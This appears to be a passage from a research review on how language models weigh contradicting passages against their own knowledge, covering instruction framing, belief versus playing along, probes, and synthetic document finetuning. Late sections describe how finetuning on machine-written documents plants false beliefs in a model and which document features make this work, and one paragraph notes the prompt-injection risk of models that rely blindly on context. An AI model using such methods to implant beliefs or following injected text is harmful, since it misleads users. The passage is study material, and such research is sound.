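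The required format can have the same effect. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, told some of the models they tested to answer with "an exact span extracted from the text", or "None" if the text didn't answer the question. A model that follows this instruction can't correct a false passage, even if it would otherwise reject the claim.

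*Task Matters* uses opposite instructions on the same questions. One prompt describes a system that "strictly answers questions based only on the given context", while another tells the model to "ignore everything given to you" and go by its own belief. In the basic version of Jeripity Venkata's test, the model saw only a contradicting sentence and then the question, with no instruction. None of these prompts instructs the model to judge whether the passage is true.

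Training can also lead a model to read a question as asking what the passage says. *Context-DPO* pairs two responses to each false passage, a "faithful" one that reasons to the passage's answer and a "stubborn" one that reasons from real facts, and adjusts the model's weights to favour the faithful one. This trains the model to treat a false passage followed by a question as a request for the passage's answer. A tester who later gives it an unframed question would see high context reliance, but the model may only have learned to respond to that format this way.

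The reading-comprehension framing is still used in training data. *COFFEQA* (2026) generates false passages with a prompt that describes them as "counterfactual reading-comprehension passages" and requires text that "unambiguously" supports the new answer.

### Recasting the passage as an opinion

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, looked for prompt wordings that make a model follow its context more closely without further training. In one of their examples, which Basmov and colleagues repeat, a passage describes Elon Musk as the owner and CEO of Twitter, but the model answers Jack Dorsey when asked who the CEO is.

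One of the two most effective remedies was to present the passage as a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's opinion. In the Twitter example, the prompt might state that Bob said Musk was the CEO, then ask who the CEO is in Bob's opinion. The other was to include worked examples with false facts in the prompt, as Si and colleagues did with GPT-3. These methods made the model follow the text significantly more faithfully across three datasets, which covered reading comprehension and identifying how two named things in a text are related.

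If anything, presenting the passage as Bob's opinion weakens its claim, since Bob may be wrong and a model can report his opinion without agreeing with it. Models still followed the passage more closely with this wording, which suggests that without it they sometimes understood the passage but took the question to be about the world. If so, scores measured without the opinion wording mix answers about what the passage says with answers about what is true, and some answers from memory that look like a failure to read are reasonable answers to a question about the facts.

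The finding is also a reason not to use context reliance as a measure of belief. The wording raised the score by asking for something other than the model's own view, so a model could score 100 percent while rejecting everything Bob said.

The opinion wording may help mainly by making clear which question the model should answer, rather than by making it read more carefully. Basmov and colleagues tested the wording on 100 reading-comprehension questions that were not written to contradict the models' knowledge, and it did not consistently beat a plain instruction to rely on the text. This result fits that explanation, but it is weak evidence.

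### The same conflicts under five tasks

*Task Matters* keeps the conflict fixed and changes the task. Each acceptable answer to a question has its own supporting passage. For a question about the main occupation in the village of Kodimunai, one passage says that many residents fish, and another says that many work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. If a model's prior answer is fishing, the second passage contradicts it.

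The test has three levels of plausibility. For example, a model may answer from memory that a boulder from an asteroid caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage can agree with this, contradict it plausibly by attributing the grooves to the gravity of Mars, or contradict it implausibly by attributing them to a dance party. The plausible contradictions are real passages that support the question's other acceptable answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones, with instructions to break real-world knowledge or logic but still fool an average person. In one sample, the US Navy buys the Whitehead torpedo from the French in 1752, although the real passages date the purchase to the 1890s.

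Each conflict then appears in five tasks:

| Task | What the model should do | Correct answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence |
| Context only | Answer from the passage and use no outside knowledge | The passage's answer |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and answer from its own belief | The prior answer |
| Context and memory | Combine both, knowing that the source may be unreliable | Both answers |
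| Two passages | Reflect everything in two passages that disagree | Both answers |

The model picks from four options in every task except the copying task. In the memory-only task, a model that followed the prompt would score the same whatever the passage claimed. For that task, the table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose its prior answer.

| Model | Questions | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
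|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,893 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 177 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 456 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,217 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,250 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7,250 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

Every model lost accuracy when the passage contradicted it, and lost more when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2, the only recent commercial model in the test, had the largest drop, 55.5 percentage points. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B scored below 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among four options, so the passage was steering them towards a particular wrong answer.

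The scoring of multiple answers explains little of the open models' drop. The prompt also allowed models to list several answers, and both answers to these questions are acceptable, but a model that listed both would get no credit, which might look like disobedience. An alternative score that gives partial credit raised the open models' results on plausible contradictions by at most about 6 points, and Mistral-7B's by only 0.2.

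Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right made the instruction even less effective. In the memory-only task, Qwen2.5-14B chose its prior answer 25.7 percent of the time with the plausible passage and 4.1 percent with the explained version. In the context-only task, the explanation raised its score from 70.2 to 85.5 percent. Because the explained passages were longer, the researchers also tested the plausible passage repeated to a similar length. Repetition also improved context-only scores, and it hurt memory-only scores less than the explanation did.

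The context-only instruction did not work perfectly either. Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's answer 41.6 percent of the time when the passage was implausible, compared with 87.4 percent when it agreed with the model's memory. Memory and passage each interfered when the model should have used the other.

Conflict between a passage and a model's memory barely affected copying. Mistral-7B's word-overlap score was 76.7 for passages that agreed with its memory, 77.3 for plausible contradictions and 85.2 for implausible ones. Giving both answers was much harder. When asked to combine memory with a plausible contradicting passage, none of the five open models selected exactly the two right options more than 2.1 percent of the time.

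To test stronger wording, the team gave Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B three versions of the instructions, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over all tasks, Mistral-7B improved from 45.7 to 49.5 percent, while OLMo2-7B fell from 45.2 to 30.8. On plausible contradictions in the memory-only task, Mistral-7B stayed between 15 and 23 percent with all three versions.

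This experiment is also a reason to be cautious about the exact figures. With the neutral wording, Mistral-7B scored higher in the context-only task on plausible contradictions (57.5 percent) than on passages that agreed with it (44.8 percent). In the main results, it scored 28.5 percent on plausible contradictions and 65.3 percent on passages that agreed with it. The comparison within the memory-only task held in both experiments, but this model's context-only results seem to depend on details of the set-up.

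These models failed to follow an instruction, but they were not necessarily gullible. The plausible passages come from real sources and support answers that the question collections accept, so switching to IT and medicine was not absurd. The memory-only task therefore shows that an instruction does not cleanly separate memory from context, and leaves open how readily the same models would accept a falsehood.

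### One sentence under two instructions

Jeripity Venkata ran a simpler comparison on newer models. He took 100 PopQA questions, split about evenly among little-known, moderately known and famous subjects, and paired each with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. One prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document" and told the model not to use prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and not the document. Five models answered every question under both prompts.

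| Model | Followed the sentence, document only | Followed the sentence, own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

These percentages appear to leave out answers that matched neither the sentence nor the model's memory, because the table above is consistent with the paper's rates for each group of subjects only if those answers are excluded. If so, under the own-knowledge prompt Claude followed the sentence on 5 of the 100 questions, kept its prior answer on 61, and gave an answer that matched neither on 34. For Gemini the counts are 6, 45 and 49. The models rarely followed the false sentence, but they also gave their prior answers less often than the table implies. Some of the unmatched answers may be scoring errors, since the scoring program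 could miss short surnames.

The subject's fame still mattered under the own-knowledge prompt. Llama followed the sentence on 55.9 percent of the questions about the least-known subjects and 27.3 percent of those about the most famous. Under the document-only prompt, all the models nearly always followed the sentence, so fame could make little difference.

The results with no instruction are the most useful for interpreting other tests. On the full set of 450 questions, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the bare sentence at least 97 percent of the time, almost as often as under the document-only prompt. These three models seem to treat a sentence followed by a question as a request to answer from the sentence. They seldom gave the false answer when asked for their own knowledge with the same kind of sentence in the prompt, so their near-perfect rates without an instruction are poor evidence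 that the sentence changed what they treated as true.

Unlike the other prompt, the own-knowledge prompt also warns that the document "may contain errors", so a model could reject the sentence because of the warning and not because of the request for its own knowledge. Separating the two would take one prompt that only asks for the model's own knowledge and another that only casts doubt on the document. Framing produced the largest differences in Jeripity Venkata's study, from 29 to 94 percentage points, and he calls it the most powerful variable there, but he did not vary how coherent or well written the passage was.

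GPT-5.5 mostly ignored the false sentence when told to, whereas GPT-5.2 kept its prior answer only a third of the time in the memory-only task. The two tests used different material as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata's wrong answers were random names of the right type, some of them absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of Rand Paul. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* supported answers that could well be right. GPT-5.2 did much better against implausible passages (71.8 percent), which suggests that telling a model to ignore a document works best when the document is easy to reject.

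### Separating misreading from conflict

A model that gives the wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question may have misread the passage, or read it correctly and answered from memory. To tell these apart, Basmov and colleagues took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer without help and wrote three versions of a one-sentence passage for each.

| Version | Passage | Where a right answer can come from | What can cause a wrong answer |
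|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights | The text or memory | Misreading |
| Contradicting | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights | The text | Misreading or conflict with memory |
| Imaginary | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights | The text | Misreading |

The third version replaces the subject with an invented one, the Zogloxians, in both the passage and the question. The model therefore has no stored answer to use or to conflict with the text, so a correct answer shows that it understood the sentence. If the same model fails on the contradicting version, where the sentence is no harder to read, conflict is the likely cause.

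The team tested GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5, all models from 2024 or earlier. All scored near the maximum on the supported and imaginary passages. On the contradicting passages, both versions of GPT-3.5 scored below 70 percent, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. The contradictions had almost no effect on Llama 2, Mixtral, or GPT-4 with the other prompt, which stressed that the answer must come word for word from the text. Without the results on the imaginary passages, the low scores could have been mistaken for poor reading comprehension.

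In 93 percent of the errors on the contradicting passages, the model replied that the text didn't contain the answer. In the other 7 percent it answered from memory, as when it replied "The Euro" to a passage that gave the Deutsche Mark as Germany's current currency. A tester who counted only answers from memory would have missed most of the effect.

The researchers then kept each question but changed the sentence so that it no longer gave an answer, which made "None" the only correct reply. They negated the sentence ("did not fight"), called it unlikely, softened it with a modal verb ("might have fought") or made it conditional, saying the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive.

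With the invented subjects, most models still handled negation well but did much worse on modal verbs and conditionals. When the researchers checked ChatGPT's errors by hand, they found that in about 95 percent of them it had ignored the change and answered "women's rights" as if the sentence were a plain statement. Memory can't explain these errors, so they are failures of reading.

When the supported and contradicting passages were changed in the same way, memory affected the answers even of models that had seemed immune to conflict. Scores were generally lower on supported passages than on imaginary ones, because a model that already associates Wollstonecraft with women's rights is more likely to give that answer when the sentence only raises it as a possibility. Most models scored higher on contradicting passages with modal verbs or conditionals, but only because a claim that disagreed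 with their memory made them more likely to reply "None", which happened to be correct. Llama 2 was an exception because it tended to answer from memory instead.

A tester who used only contradicting passages would therefore have overestimated how well most of these models understood conditionals. Such a test can also underestimate understanding, as it did for GPT-3.5 on plain statements. The gap between the imaginary and contradicting scores measures the influence of memory, which neither score can measure alone.

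Invented subjects are an imperfect control. A model with no information about the Zogloxians has still learned what kinds of causes people fight for, and an odd name may suggest a puzzle or fiction. Each version has only 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by 2 percentage points. The questions were also selected based on ChatGPT's knowledge, so other models may not have learned some of the supported facts, though the questions were easy.

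Explicit instructions to ignore outside knowledge improved most scores but didn't remove the pattern. Having the model also check whether the text contained evidence for its answer usually helped more. These results are for older models. The newer models in Jeripity Venkata's test almost always followed plain contradicting sentences when told to use only the document, but a test with plain sentences can't show whether they would still misread a conditional.

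### When the document should decide

Many systems in use ask a model to answer from a document. Basmov and colleagues give the examples of information extraction, claim verification and RAG, which rest on the premise that the text is more authoritative or more up to date than the model's memory. Someone checking whether a contract allows early termination wants to know what this contract says, and an answer based on how such contracts usually read would be a serious mistake. A model that checks whether an article supports a claim must go by what the article says, even if the article is wrong.

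Ming and colleagues distinguish factual hallucinations, where a model's output departs from established knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, where it departs from the supplied context. They argue that the second kind matters especially in healthcare, finance and law, where unsupported answers can have severe consequences. A test that measures only faithfulness is the right one for an operator who has chosen the documents carefully. False passages are useful in such a test because a model can't score well on them by relying on what it already knows.

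The argument is weaker when nobody has checked the documents. Ming and colleagues also justify their test by noting that documents on the internet vary in credibility and may repeat false claims, but an operator would least want the model to repeat those claims in that situation. A user who asks a search assistant why branches float wants the real reason, even if the operator's prompt tells the assistant to use only the retrieved pages. A high score on magnetic wood then predicts that the assistant will repeat a bad page's error to the user.

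Ming and colleagues count a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer, so a model could report the passage's claim, add that it is false, and still pass. But the score would not distinguish this response from one that only repeated the claim, although the difference matters a great deal to the person reading the response.

Training a model to follow documents more closely doesn't resolve the tension. *Task Matters* warns that blind reliance on the context could increase the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. An operator therefore needs to know how a system behaves both when its documents are right and when they are wrong. A framed test on false passages can partly show this, if the operator reads the score as how often the model follows the passage, not how often its answers are true.

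## Changed belief, playing along or copying

A model may answer "Taiwan" because it has changed its belief, is playing along or is copying. A tester can tell these apart by asking other questions, since each would lead to different answers.

### What each explanation predicts

Take a passage that consists of one false sentence, "The capital of France is London."

| Question | Belief updating | Playing along | Copying |
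|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | London | London | London |
| Which river runs through the French capital? | The Thames | The Thames | The Seine |
| In reality, what is the capital of France? | London | Paris | London |
| What is the capital of France? (the sentence now reads "is not London") | Paris | Paris | London |
| What is the capital of France? (new session, no sentence) | Paris | Paris | Paris |

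The first row is the standard test. The river question can expose copying because the sentence names no river, so a model that only copies has to answer from its weights. The negated sentence can also expose copying. Only the question about reality distinguishes belief updating from playing along.

These predictions assume that the model can connect two facts. A model that can't might accept London and still answer "the Seine", so "the Thames" is stronger evidence against copying than "the Seine" is for it. The explanations can also combine. A model might play along with a passage while seeing the word "London" also makes it a little more likely to give that answer.

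### Believing and accepting

In 1992 the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen each distinguished belief from acceptance, which means taking a claim as a premise for some purpose. Belief responds to evidence, and people generally can't adopt beliefs at will or drop them when they change tasks. But people can choose to accept a claim, and can do so in just one setting. For example, a defence lawyer may argue from the premise that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks.

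Playing along resembles acceptance. When someone gives a model a passage and a question, they set a purpose, and the model can rely on the passage for that purpose alone.

This requires some ability to distinguish saying a sentence from vouching for it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested for this ability using sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The researchers told 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, that a character named Robin had said such a sentence, and asked whether it made sense.

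When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence more often, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of ordinary coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the classroom setting alone does not explain the change. But the models may have been applying a learned rule about the paradox, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. The experiment also tested how models judge someone else's words. It makes playing along plausible, but it does not show that a model's own answer of "London" is a recitation.

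### Criteria for belief in a model

Researchers have also proposed criteria for when a language model has beliefs at all. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, started from an undemanding idea by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may as well call a raccoon's stored information "belief" because the same logic predicts its behaviour. They then looked for several properties that beliefs should have:

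- The model gives the same answer when the wording changes.
- If it accepts that a viper is a vertebrate, it accepts that a viper has a brain.
- If it denies that a viper has a brain, it denies that a viper is a vertebrate.
- When one fact changes, unrelated facts stay the same.

The models had about 100 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They gave matching answers to paraphrases of the same question 69.5 percent of the time on one dataset and 25.8 percent on another. When they judged a claim correctly, they also judged its consequence correctly 85.6 percent of the time. But when they denied the consequence, they denied the original claim only 16.5 percent of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

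The same checks, applied to a passage, would help to expose copying, but they can't separate belief from playing along. Someone who has read a novel in which London is the capital of France will also answer paraphrased questions consistently, say that the French capital is on the Thames and still name Madrid as the capital of Spain.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, treat a belief as defective if it is false, a criterion that could separate changed belief from playing along. In their example, a person who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant isn't making a mistake just because it is false, but a person who believed it would be.

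Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs by this standard. Its internal states do their job if they help to predict the next word, even if they misrepresent the world. Further training can change what counts as doing that job, for example when human raters reward truthful answers. They acknowledge that raters can only reward what they take to be true.

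Their criterion suggests that an answer to a reading-comprehension question, such as "Néma" when ChatGPT's passage names it as the capital of France, needn't express a belief. Training that rewards the passage's answer whether or not it is true, as in *Context-DPO*, gives a model no incentive to hold its answers to a standard of truth.

Hofweber and colleagues also define a measure of credence, or strength of belief, in a claim *p*:

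cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree when someone asks whether *p* is true, and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that disagree. The formula leaves out evasive replies.

In an invented example, a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is. The model gives agreeing replies a probability of 60 percent, disagreeing replies 20 percent and evasive replies 20 percent. The formula gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which indicates a fairly strong belief, although the user only asked the model to suppose the claim. Hofweber and colleagues define the measure for a question without such an opening, and say it measures only "revealed belief" because it would fail for a model that can lie. Playing along causes a similar failure, because the reply can differ from what the model treats as true.

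### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

This problem affects measurements in EoBench, the 2026 yes/no test. Du and colleagues wrote each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, varying the grammar, the stated source, the degree of certainty and the tone. For each of the 16 models they analysed, they ranked the 19 forms by how often the model followed the context. They then averaged each form's rank across models and compared these averages with those that random shuffling would produce.

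| Rank compared with chance | Forms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher | Child-directed, imperative, formal, appeal to authority, supposition, emotional appeal | "Suppose London is the capital of France." |
| No significant difference | Plain statement, presupposition, material conditional, hearsay, strong certainty, informal, poetic, social media, sarcasm | "The capital of France is London." |
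| Significantly lower | Counterfactual, belief report, weak certainty, rhetorical question | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." |

Du and colleagues describe the test as a way to measure belief updates, and treat agreement with the false claim as a sign that the model has accepted it. Suppositions rank high on the test, which makes this interpretation hard to defend. A speaker who says "suppose" asks the listener to take something as a premise and gives no information about whether it is true. If a model then denies that Paris is the capital, it has done what the speaker asked. A person could go along with the same supposition without changing their beliefs about France.

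The counterfactual describes an imaginary situation in which Berlin is not the capital of Germany. Since Berlin is the capital, a reader can accept the whole sentence and still correctly answer "Paris". A low rate here may show that a model understood the grammar, and not that it resisted a false claim.

Neither form asserts that London is the capital of France, so a measure of belief should rank both near the bottom. Playing along explains why they differ, because only the supposition is a request for the listener to adopt the premise.

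Copying explains the ranking less well. Models followed belief reports significantly less than chance would predict, even though "My brother believes the capital of France is London" contains the same key words as the plain statement. Yes/no questions also prevent a model from answering by repeating "London", although it could still say yes whenever the question mentions a city from the sentence. There are some signs of shallow reading, since sarcasm did not rank significantly low, although anyone who catches the irony of "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" will take it as a denial.

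Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less than smaller ones, and in several cases the differences between types of wording grew with size. Versions trained to follow instructions generally followed the claims less than the base versions, but the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 percent more. All the models had between 1 and 30 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the largest current systems.

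### Asking about reality

EoBench has no question that requires a model to return from the supposition to the real world. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) included one in a test of older models. One of their items begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with". They compared the probabilities a model gave to "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word.

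In another version, the second sentence began "In reality, families feed cats with". Both versions contain the word "vegetarians", so a model that chooses "cabbages" only because it associates the two words will choose it in both. A model that reasons within the premise will switch to "fish" when the sentence begins "In reality". The table gives the share of generated items on which each model preferred the word that fits the false premise.

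| Model | "Because cats are carnivores" | "If cats were vegetarians" | "If cats were vegetarians", then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |

Only GPT-3 mostly returned to "fish", and it still preferred "cabbages" on 28 percent of items. The other models barely changed their preference, so their choices probably came from word association. On a smaller set from psychology experiments, GPT-3's preference for the word that fits the premise fell only from 68.8 to 56.2 percent.

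Another experiment replaced the cats with "pets", whose diet the models could not know. The opening "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so "In fact, people feed the pets with" should end in "fish" rather than "cabbages". GPT-3 preferred "fish" on 47.6 percent of generated items after this opening, 32.2 percent after "Because the pets are vegetarians" and 73.8 percent with no opening. The grammar had some effect, but the word "vegetarians" made the model more likely to choose "cabbages" even when the sentence implied that the pets were not vegetarians.

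Li and colleagues also found that on items where a model more strongly preferred the true answer ("fish") without any opening, it tended to more strongly prefer the false one ("cabbages") within the premise. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that follows a false premise knew the real fact only weakly.

For newer models, the closest equivalent to "In reality" is Jeripity Venkata's instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.5 rarely followed the false sentence under that instruction, which playing along would explain. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 often still followed the false sentence. If they were playing along, they didn't stop when told to, so copying or a temporary change in what they treated as true may explain some of their answers.

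### Words already in the prompt

A weaker form of copying occurs even when no sentence in the prompt answers the question. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models assign a higher probability to any word that already appeared in the prompt. They asked what colour mangoes are on the inside, after a sentence about white bananas, a sentence about Ottawa or the random word "Promotion". In all three cases, a word from that earlier text became more likely as the answer.

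They tested five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of a distracting word typically started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False sentences, such as the statement that bananas are green inside, had a stronger effect than true ones.

Niu and colleagues point out that this is not a context-memory conflict, because the question is not about the false claim. For example, after a sentence naming Moscow as the capital of Germany, they would ask for the capital of Nigeria. This is useful here because someone who believed the sentence, or played along with it, would have no reason to answer "Moscow".

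On questions about capital cities, a distracting sentence reduced the average gap between the logits of the correct word and the distracting word from 10.76 to 7.69. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a gap of 7.69 still makes the correct word about 2,200 times as likely. An effect this small could change an uncertain answer but would rarely change a firm one. It may be stronger in a real conflict, where the word in the passage also answers the question.

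The team traced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B to a small share of its attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. For capital cities, they identified 36 of 1,024 heads. Switching these off widened the gap with the distracting sentence to 13.20 and barely affected the model's other abilities.

A tester could use the same method on a conflicting passage. If a model still gives the passage's answer with these heads switched off, this type of copying probably did not produce it. The relevant heads differ by type of fact, so the tester would need to find them for each type. An easier control is to put the same word in an irrelevant sentence, such as "London has many parks", and measure how often the model answers "London".

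### Following the consequences

A model that has taken in a new fact should be able to reason from it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TRACK, a set of 1,500 questions that each require several facts. One question is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that still takes Rishi Sunak to be prime minister must switch to Keir Starmer, then work out who his wife is and where she was born.

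The researchers asked each model about every fact ten times, closed-book, and counted a fact as known if the model's most frequent answer was correct. They then supplied the facts the model lacked and asked the full question. Under their strictest score, an answer passes only if it is correct and the written reasoning includes every required fact.

On the questions drawn from Wikidata, the strict score of Qwen-3 1.7B rose from 4.5 to 83.6 percent when it received the missing facts. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) rose from 22.9 to 70.8 percent, while Llama 3.2 11B (2024) barely changed, from 12.5 to 13.1 percent. Llama gave the right final answer 34.0 percent of the time, but often without the right facts in its reasoning, so the final answer alone would have overstated how much it used the new facts. Feng and colleagues explain that a model can reason from an outdated fact, such as a former president,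 and still be right by coincidence, for example because the spouses of the old and new presidents were born in the same place.

A model can score low without ignoring a fact. In the programming questions, o4-mini included all the required facts in its reasoning 77.0 percent of the time but passed the strict score only 40.6 percent of the time, because that score also required a working program. Irrelevant material can also lower scores. When the prompt combined missing facts from 500 questions, Qwen-3 1.7B's score on the Wikidata questions fell to 22.2 percent, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8 percent.

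High scores on TRACK are evidence against simple copying, provided that the last step depends on something the model already knew. If the model didn't know the birthplace either, the prompt would include that fact too, and the model could copy the answer. TRACK can't separate belief from playing along, because a model can reason from a premise without believing it. Its facts are also true, so a model has no reason to answer differently within the premise than about reality.

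### Truth signals inside the model

Another approach is to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. Researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations whether a sentence is true. These probes often rely on a single direction in the activations, so a sentence's position along that direction roughly indicates whether it is true.

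Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how the preceding text affects this signal. When they placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a claim, the probes generally responded. They also altered a model's internal representation of a premise along the truth direction to see whether the signal for the conclusion would also change. Their results suggest that the direction helps carry information from the context into the model's inferences.

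A false passage can therefore affect more than the wording of the answer. But Schouten and colleagues found that text that should have been irrelevant to a claim often moved the probe's signal too, so a shift alone is poor evidence of belief. A tester could compare "The capital of France is London" with "Suppose the capital of France is London". If both move the signal equally, the probe is detecting premises as well as beliefs.

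### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Researchers can also train a false fact into a model's weights and compare the effect with that of a fact that appears only in the prompt. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes many documents that assume the fact is true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and researchers train the target model on them.

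*Believe It or Not* (2025) examined what makes this work. It started with poor documents that contradicted the intended false story, supported it vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised different features of the documents. Making them consistent with the story and more direct in stating the fact helped a great deal, while making them look realistic helped much less. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing all affiliations, had little effect.

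A person weighing evidence would care who made a claim and whether the document looked genuine. The weak effect of source suggests that the models here respond mainly to repetition and consistency. This fits the view of Hofweber and colleagues that finetuning can change a model's beliefs, but only by modifying the model from outside, not through the model's own response to evidence.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares putting a false fact in the prompt with training it into the model's weights. The researchers trained each model in one set on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They also tried a hybrid method with 200 to 500 documents per fact. Each document followed a marked block in the prompt that stated the fact, so the model learned to write as if facts in that block were true. The hybrid worked better than putting the fact in the original model's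 prompt. But the models abandoned the belief when a user pushed back over several turns, and it withstood pressure less well than belief from ordinary synthetic document finetuning.

This result is evidence against treating a fact in the prompt as equivalent to a fact in the weights. Whether it shows that the model was only playing along depends on how easily the same model gives up facts it learned in ordinary training. GPT-5.5 usually abandoned its closed-book answer when Jeripity Venkata showed it one contradicting sentence. A model that gives up true answers that easily may give up a false one for the same reason, so a tester needs to apply the same pressure to both.

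### Does the difference matter if the weights stay the same?

A passage doesn't change the model's weights, so the old answer returns once the tester removes the passage, whether the model had changed its belief, played along or copied. If a change in belief had to last after the passage was removed, no passage could cause one. The argument against calling context reliance "belief updating" would then be true by definition, and no experiment with passages could test it.

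That requirement seems too strict. Suppose a woman with severe memory loss reads in a note that her sister has moved to Lyon. Until she puts the note away and forgets it, she may sincerely believe her sister lives there, correct someone who says Paris and address a letter to Lyon. A model can behave similarly during one conversation, even though the information disappears when the conversation ends.

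A change in the weights is not enough for belief either. Hase and colleagues edited single facts in their small models, then asked a different question about the same person. The edit should not have affected that answer, but even with their best method it stayed the same less than half the time. The edit lasted, but the related facts did not stay consistent the way a person's beliefs usually do.

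We can distinguish changed belief from playing along whenever we can ask the model what is true outside the premise. If a model told that London is the capital of France answers "London" to the ordinary question but "Paris" when asked about reality, it was playing along. If it answers "London" to both, says the French capital is on the Thames, and books a trip to London when the user later asks to visit the French capital, "playing along" is a poor description. The model treats the claim as true for the rest of the conversation, which could harm a user who relies on it.

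The harder case is a pair of models that give identical replies to every possible question in every setting. On Dennett's view, attributing beliefs is justified by how well it predicts behaviour, so the two models would not differ in what they believe. Hofweber and colleagues could still find a difference, because their criterion depends on what training selected for. But a model has the same training history before and after it reads a passage, so training history alone can't show whether the passage changed a belief.

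## True documents that correct a model's mistakes

Most of the tests described so far give a model a false passage and check whether it abandons a true answer. But people who connect a model to a document collection usually hope that true documents will correct the model's mistakes. Kortukov and colleagues tested this case and found that models rarely keep a wrong answer after reading a true passage. They concluded that models' tendency to ignore documents is not a significant problem in practice.

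### Starting from the model's own errors

The team used six public collections in which each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Three of them, Natural Questions, NewsQA and TriviaQA, also appear in the studies of swapped names. The others are SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), SearchQA (quiz questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). They tested five models from 2023 and early 2024: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

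Each model first answered the questions closed-book. The researchers discarded the correct answers, since a true passage cannot contradict them, and then the wrong answers that the passage did not contradict, such as those that were merely too vague. They used a small model called BEM to judge whether an answer meant the same as the expected one, and an entailment checker to find contradictions. This left 6,916 of the 12,836 Natural Questions items for Llama 2 7B, but only 1,185 of the 7,785 TriviaQA items for Mixtral, which had answered most of the questions correctly.

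Scoring errors are especially harmful in this design. If a model answers "50–140 cm" and the expected answer is "0.5–1.4 m", a strict scoring program marks the correct answer wrong. When the model repeats that answer after reading the passage, the tester records a refusal to update. With exact-match scoring and no filters, Llama 2 7B seemed to keep 7.3 percent of its wrong answers on Natural Questions, compared with 1.4 percent in the main results.

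For the open-book step, the researchers tried 30 instructions on training questions and, for each collection, chose the one that produced the most correct answers. For four of the six collections, the best instruction was to answer "by extracting information directly from the context".

### How often the correction worked

The table shows how often three of the models kept their wrong answer and how often they switched to the correct one. In the remaining cases they switched to another answer that the scoring program marked as wrong.

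| Questions | Llama 2 7B kept | Llama 2 7B corrected | Mixtral kept | Mixtral corrected | GPT-3.5 kept | GPT-3.5 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
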